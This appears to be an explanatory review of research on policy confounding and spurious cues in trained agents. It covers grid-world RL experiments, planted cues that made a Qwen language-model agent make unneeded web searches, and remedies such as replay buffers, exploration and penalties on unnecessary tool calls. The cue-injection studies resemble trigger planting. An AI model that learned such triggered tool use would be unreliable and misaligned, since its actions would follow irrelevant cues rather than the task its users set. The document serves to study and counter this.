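Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that learns only from recent runs of the current policy. They then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agents slip between the upper and lower paths. After slipping, the agents could no longer choose the correct goal. Every location was familiar to them, and they could have taken the same routes in the original maze. But trained agents rarely did, so they had little recent experience of being on the lower path after a green signal.

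### Enough information for one policy

Suau and colleagues describe the problem in terms of representations. A representation $\Phi(s)$ is the part of the state $s$ that the agent uses. It is *Markov* if it contains everything needed to predict the reward of each action and the next value of $\Phi$. In the T-maze, the initial signal and current location together form a Markov representation. Location alone is not enough, because reaching the green goal can earn either 1 or −1.

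A *π-Markov* representation has to make these predictions only for the states and actions that occur under one policy, $\pi$. If the policy always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, location alone is enough from the second step onward.

According to Proposition 1 in the paper, if no variable can be removed from a Markov representation, then for any policy there is a π-Markov representation that uses only the same variables, and sometimes fewer of them. It can need fewer because a policy may visit only some of the states, which leaves fewer distinctions to make. For an agent that never moves, the representation needs no variables.

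A further theorem shows that whenever fewer variables are enough, policy confounding is responsible. For some state and action, seeing a value of the representation then has different implications from setting it, either for the next state or for the reward:

$$R^\pi(\Phi(s),a)\neq R^\pi(do(\Phi(s)),a).$$

An agent that follows its usual route to the green goal earns 1, but an agent placed there may earn 1 or −1, depending on which signal it saw.

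These results show that a policy can ignore the cause without losing return, but not that training will make it do so. Suau and colleagues suggest that training can do this through forgetting. While the agent still tries different routes, it loses reward if it ignores the signal. Once it has settled on a route for each color, it can ignore the signal without losing reward, and further training can make the network forget how to use it. They therefore expect the problem to appear mainly late in training.

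The agent may also start using irrelevant cues. If every episode starts in the same place and the agent always takes the same route, it can choose its next action from a clock alone. Suau and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Song and colleagues in which game-playing agents appeared to rely on the game timer and background clouds.

### Better in training, then worse off the path

The experiments used the T-maze and two other small grid worlds, with ten training runs per setting. In Key2Door, the agent collects a key at one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. In training, it always starts near the key, so it already has the key whenever it gets close to the door. In the test, it starts close to the door without the key. In Diversion, the best route stays in the top row, and in the test an obstacle forces the agent into the bottom row.

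In all three worlds, PPO's return in the test version first rose along with its training return, then fell as the agent settled on one way of doing the task. The fall is evidence that the agent's reliance on the cue grew rather than merely persisted.

Suau and colleagues also measured the agent's reliance on the signal directly in the T-maze. They switched the signal's color in the agent's stored observations, left everything else unchanged, and recorded how much its action probabilities changed. Before training, the signal had almost no effect. After 10,000 steps it had a strong effect at the upper right of the maze, near the goals, so the agent had learned to use the cause there. By 30,000 steps this effect had weakened, and by 100,000 it had disappeared, while the signal's effect at the starting location grew.

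The remedies all broaden the agent's experience. One is to use DQN, an algorithm that learns from a store of past experiences, including those of earlier policies. When the store could hold 100,000 experiences, DQN performed optimally in both versions of each world, even long after its policy had settled. When the store could hold only 10,000, its return on the ice declined because recent, similar runs had replaced the early exploratory ones. Having the agent continue to choose random actions 10% of the time prevented the decline even with the small store.

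Replacing 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones during training kept its return on the ice steady. Random actions also helped in Diversion, but not in Key2Door.

The difference may lie in how many accidents it takes to produce a distinguishing case. In the T-maze, one wrong move at the start can put the agent on the wrong path. In Key2Door, the agent has to drift all the way to the door without the key. Suppose the key is in cell 0, the agent starts in cell 2 and heads for the key, and one move in ten goes the wrong way. The probability of reaching cell 6 before cell 0 is then

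$$\frac{9^2-1}{9^6-1}\approx 0.00015,$$

or about one episode in 6,600. Random actions at this rate would almost never show the agent what happens at the door without a key.

Suau and colleagues designed these worlds to expose the problem and leave open how common it is in realistic tasks.

### Small updates for common cases

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, argues that the advantage function, a standard component of many reinforcement learning algorithms, can reduce policy confounding. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO change the probability of each action the agent tried according to a score. The score can be $Q(s,a)$, the return expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$, or the advantage, $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the average return expected from that state. Engineers usually prefer the advantage because it makes the updates less noisy.

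Suppose the estimate of $V$ uses only the representation $\Phi(s)$. Suau shows that the advantage is then

$$A_\Phi(s,a)=\big(1-P^\pi(s,a\mid\Phi(s))\big)\big(Q(s,a)-\tilde Q\big).$$

Here $P^\pi$ is the share of this state and action among all cases with the same $\Phi(s)$, and $\tilde Q$ is the average value of the other cases. The first factor makes the score small for common cases but not for rare ones.

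Suau illustrates this with a version of Key2Door in which the agent can see whether it has the key, but its representation includes only its location. The table describes an agent next to the door, where moving right opens the door if the agent has the key. $Q$ for moving right is always 1 with the key and 0 without it.

| Probability of choosing the best action | Share of visits with the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
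|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

If the score is $Q$, every successful visit strongly reinforces moving right, and a visit without the key does nothing to discourage it. If the score is the advantage instead, a success hardly changes a policy that is already good, while a rare failure changes it a lot.

Averaged over unlimited experience, however, the two scores give the same update, so the advantage can help only because training uses small samples. Its large weight on rare cases may not be the main benefit, since a batch of 32 experiences from a good policy will almost never include a visit without the key. Its small updates for common cases may matter more, because they push the agent less toward a single route. In the T-maze, agents trained with the advantage kept using a variety of routes, while those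 trained with $Q$ settled on one for each color.

The experiments used PPO and a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, in the same three grid worlds. Agents trained with the advantage did well in both the training and test versions, while those trained with $Q$ did poorly in the test versions. Suau measured reliance on the cause at three points in training. After 100,000 steps in the T-maze, agents trained with $Q$ ignored the signal everywhere except at the start, but those trained with the advantage used it throughout.

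This seems to conflict with the 2023 results, because PPO normally uses the advantage but those agents failed. Suau suspects normalization explains the discrepancy. Most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which cancels the difference between small and large updates. When Suau turned normalization on in Key2Door, the agents did poorly in the test version. Larger batches helped agents trained with $Q$ in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the T-maze.

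Normalization and batch size affected whether the agent kept using the cause, even though neither changes the return it is supposed to maximize. Suau does not claim that the advantage guarantees causal representations and draws no conclusions about more complex tasks. The theorem also assumes that the estimates of $Q$ reflect the full state, as they do when they come from the returns of actual runs.

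### Web searches for mathematics questions

*Spurious Tool Use* tests whether language-model agents learn a planted cue. The agent, a 7-billion-parameter model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could search the web or run Python code. Its training set contained 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics questions from the DeepMath collection. In each experiment, the researchers added one cue to every question of one type and left the other type unchanged. They trained the agent with GRPO, which samples several answers to each question (eight here) and reinforces those that earn more reward than the others. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

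Three cues had some association with searching: a label that resembled an entry in a web index, a tag with the word "reference", and an instruction to put the answer between tags. To measure the agent's reliance on each cue, the researchers asked it each test question with and without the cue and compared how often it searched. The test questions, none of which required a search, came from DeepMath and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the agent had not trained on. The table gives the increase in search calls due to each cue, in percentage points.

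| Cue added to the factual questions | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 19.9 | 39.2 |
| Answer tags | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| Reference tag | 7.7 | 20.1 |

In agents that had trained without a cue, the increase was at most 1.8 points.

Unneeded searches did not always show up as a large loss of accuracy. With the web-index label, the agent's search rate on GSM8K was 40.1%, but its accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 84.4% without the label. With the answer tags, the search rate was 9.5%, yet accuracy fell from 93.4% to 81.6%. Unneeded searches can hardly account for all of that drop, so the tags probably lowered accuracy in other ways too.

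The researchers also varied the share of training examples with the answer tags in which the question called for a search. When that share was 80% to 100%, the tags raised the search rate on DeepMath by 11.7 to 21.7 points. At 70% and below, the increase was 2.1 points or less. This looks like a threshold, but its exact position is uncertain because each figure comes from one training run.

### Does competence breed shortcuts?

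Cues in the mathematics questions had a much weaker effect. The researchers tested whether cues associated with programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, made the agent run Python code on factual questions. The largest increase was 5.2 points, but the same cue produced a 4.1-point increase in an agent that had never trained with it.

*Spurious Tool Use* attributes the difference to competence. Over 30 training steps, accuracy on factual validation questions rose from about 45% to about 75%, while accuracy on the mathematics questions stayed between 45% and 50%. The paper concludes that agents may become more vulnerable to shortcuts as they get better at using a tool.

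The programming cues might instead have failed because they were weaker. To check this, the researchers swapped them with the search-related ones. Search-related cues in the mathematics questions still didn't make the agent run more code on factual questions. Programming cues in the factual questions raised the search rate by at most 3.5 points. The cue therefore had a large effect only when the agent was learning the task *and* the cue fitted the tool.

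The swap does not establish that competence is what matters. Before training, the model answered 58.2% of the DeepMath test questions and 25.4% of the factual ones correctly. After training without cues, it answered 56.4% and 55.2% correctly. So even after training, it was no better at the factual test questions than at the DeepMath ones, although it was better at the factual questions in the validation set. In both sets, it improved much more on the factual questions.

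A more modest explanation is that an agent has to use a tool regularly, and earn reward by doing so, before training can link the tool to any cue. If training on mathematics hardly changed the agent's behavior, it had little opportunity to teach the agent any reason for running code, right or wrong. This would explain why no shortcut formed early on, but it doesn't imply that a competent agent becomes more vulnerable as it improves further. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it used only two types of question, one model, 30 training steps and one run per condition.

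*Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) offers another possibility, based on models that answer multiple-choice questions accompanied by an annotation. The models followed the annotation more often when it had marked the correct option more reliably in training. The paper suggests simplicity bias as one explanation, meaning that training may favor the annotation when following it is easier to learn than solving the task. If so, a model should be most vulnerable where the task is hardest for it, roughly the opposite of what the competence account predicts.

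### Penalizing unnecessary calls

*Spurious Tool Use* added a penalty to the reward to remove the shortcut. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each tool call was necessary to answer the question, and each unnecessary call reduced the reward by 0.5. The effect of the search-related cues on mathematics questions then fell to at most 0.3 points, and overall accuracy on those questions did not fall.

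It is not obvious why this worked. In training, the cue accompanied every factual question and no mathematics question. A policy that searches whenever it sees the cue would therefore make the same calls as one that searches on every factual question, and incur the same penalties. The penalty alone does not favor either policy.

The penalty could have worked indirectly. Agents trained without it occasionally searched on mathematics questions even without the cue. Penalizing those searches may have taught the agent not to search on mathematics questions, and this could have outweighed the cue. Or the agent may have searched less on every kind of question. Its search rate on factual questions would help distinguish these explanations, but the published results for the penalty cover only mathematics.

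### The same training can strengthen or weaken a cue

*Of Chains and Gains* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that competence itself does not make models rely on cues. If it did, models that improved by similar amounts should become similarly reliant. The researchers used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to rate image quality from 1 to 5, rewarding ratings close to the human average. Each prompt also contained a cue in one of two versions. In one condition, the cue matched whether the human rating was high or low for about 90% of the images. In the other, the researchers shuffled the cues so that they carried no information.

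To measure reliance, they kept the image the same and switched the cue. The table shows how much the model's rating changed.

| Cue | Before training | After training with shuffled cues | After training with predictive cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the source as good or bad | 0.235 | 0.006 | 1.360 |
| Suggested rating of 4.50 or 1.50 | 0.820 | 0.007 | 1.372 |
| Long or short irrelevant text | −0.034 | −0.009 | 0.587 |
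| Letter A or B | −0.013 | −0.004 | 0.108 |

With the same algorithm and reward, training nearly eliminated the model's reliance on the suggested rating when the source descriptions were shuffled, but increased it by two thirds when they were predictive. The models got better at the task in both conditions, with the rank correlation between their ratings and the human ones rising from 0.571 to 0.821 with shuffled descriptions and from 0.727 to 0.881 with predictive ones. When the researchers reversed the predictive descriptions, the correlation fell to −0.027.

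In this experiment, using the cue did increase return. The model judged images imperfectly, so a cue that was right for 90% of the training images added information, much as the dashboard gauge did in the earlier example. Better optimization then leads toward the cue despite the counterexamples. Relying on the cue may also have made the model slightly worse at judging images. With no cue in the prompt, the model trained on predictive source descriptions reached a correlation of 0.781, compared with 0.821 for the model trained on shuffled descriptions.

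However, policy confounding could not occur in this experiment because rating an image takes only one step, so the model's output never affected its next input.

### Exploration and varied starting states

An agent that learns by acting has an advantage over one that learns from recordings, because it can produce its own distinguishing cases. The T-maze experiments measured this with random action rates of 10% and 20%. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a case where longer episodes helped. Agents earned reward for eating apples and could pick up shields to protect themselves from monsters. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, so agents trained on short episodes learned to collect shields and kept doing so after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes also experienced times without monsters, and they behaved almost identically to agents trained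 on 200-step episodes.

Varied starting states can have a similar effect. *Explore-Go* (2024) proposes beginning each training episode with pure exploration and treating the state the agent reaches as its starting state. In Key2Door, this could sometimes leave the agent near the door without the key. A follow-up paper, *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024), reports that the method improved performance even in states the agent could not have reached in training. The method also performed significantly better than one that explored more but estimated the value of states less accurately, so more exploration is not always better. These gains are only indirect evidence that agents relied less on a spurious cue.

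Exploration also can't separate features that the agent can't influence. *Seeing is not Believing* (2023) makes this point about correlations between parts of the state. For example, a car can brake at random moments, but if traffic is always heavier in daylight, nothing the car does will empty the road at noon.

With ordinary training, more optimization can help if distinguishing cases keep occurring, as they did in the Cheese on a Dish maze of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. But in the T-maze, such cases became rarer as the policy improved, and longer training made the agent rely more on its location.

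### Measuring reliance during training

The most direct way to find out whether reliance on a cue grows with return is to measure both at many points in the same training run. Suau and colleagues measured both in grid worlds, but only at three or four points. No study of language-model agents seems to have tracked both during training for a planted cue. *Spurious Tool Use* tracked accuracy during training but reported the cue's effect only before and after.

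Such a study could distinguish the competing explanations by when reliance on the cue appears. If the cue can affect the agent only once it uses a tool regularly, the effect should appear at that point and then level off. If competence makes agents more vulnerable, the effect should keep growing as they improve. Under simplicity bias, it should appear early, before the agent can do the task well. Under policy confounding, it should increase late, after return has stopped rising and the agent's behavior has become repetitive.

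The researchers would need several runs per condition and far more than 30 training steps. They could also train some agents to be proficient in Python before introducing the cue, to separate skill from ongoing improvement. Knowing when reliance on the cue grows would also help engineers decide when to stop training. If it grows only after return has levelled off, they could avoid it by stopping earlier, but if it grows while the agent is still learning the task, stopping early would also leave the agent less skilled.
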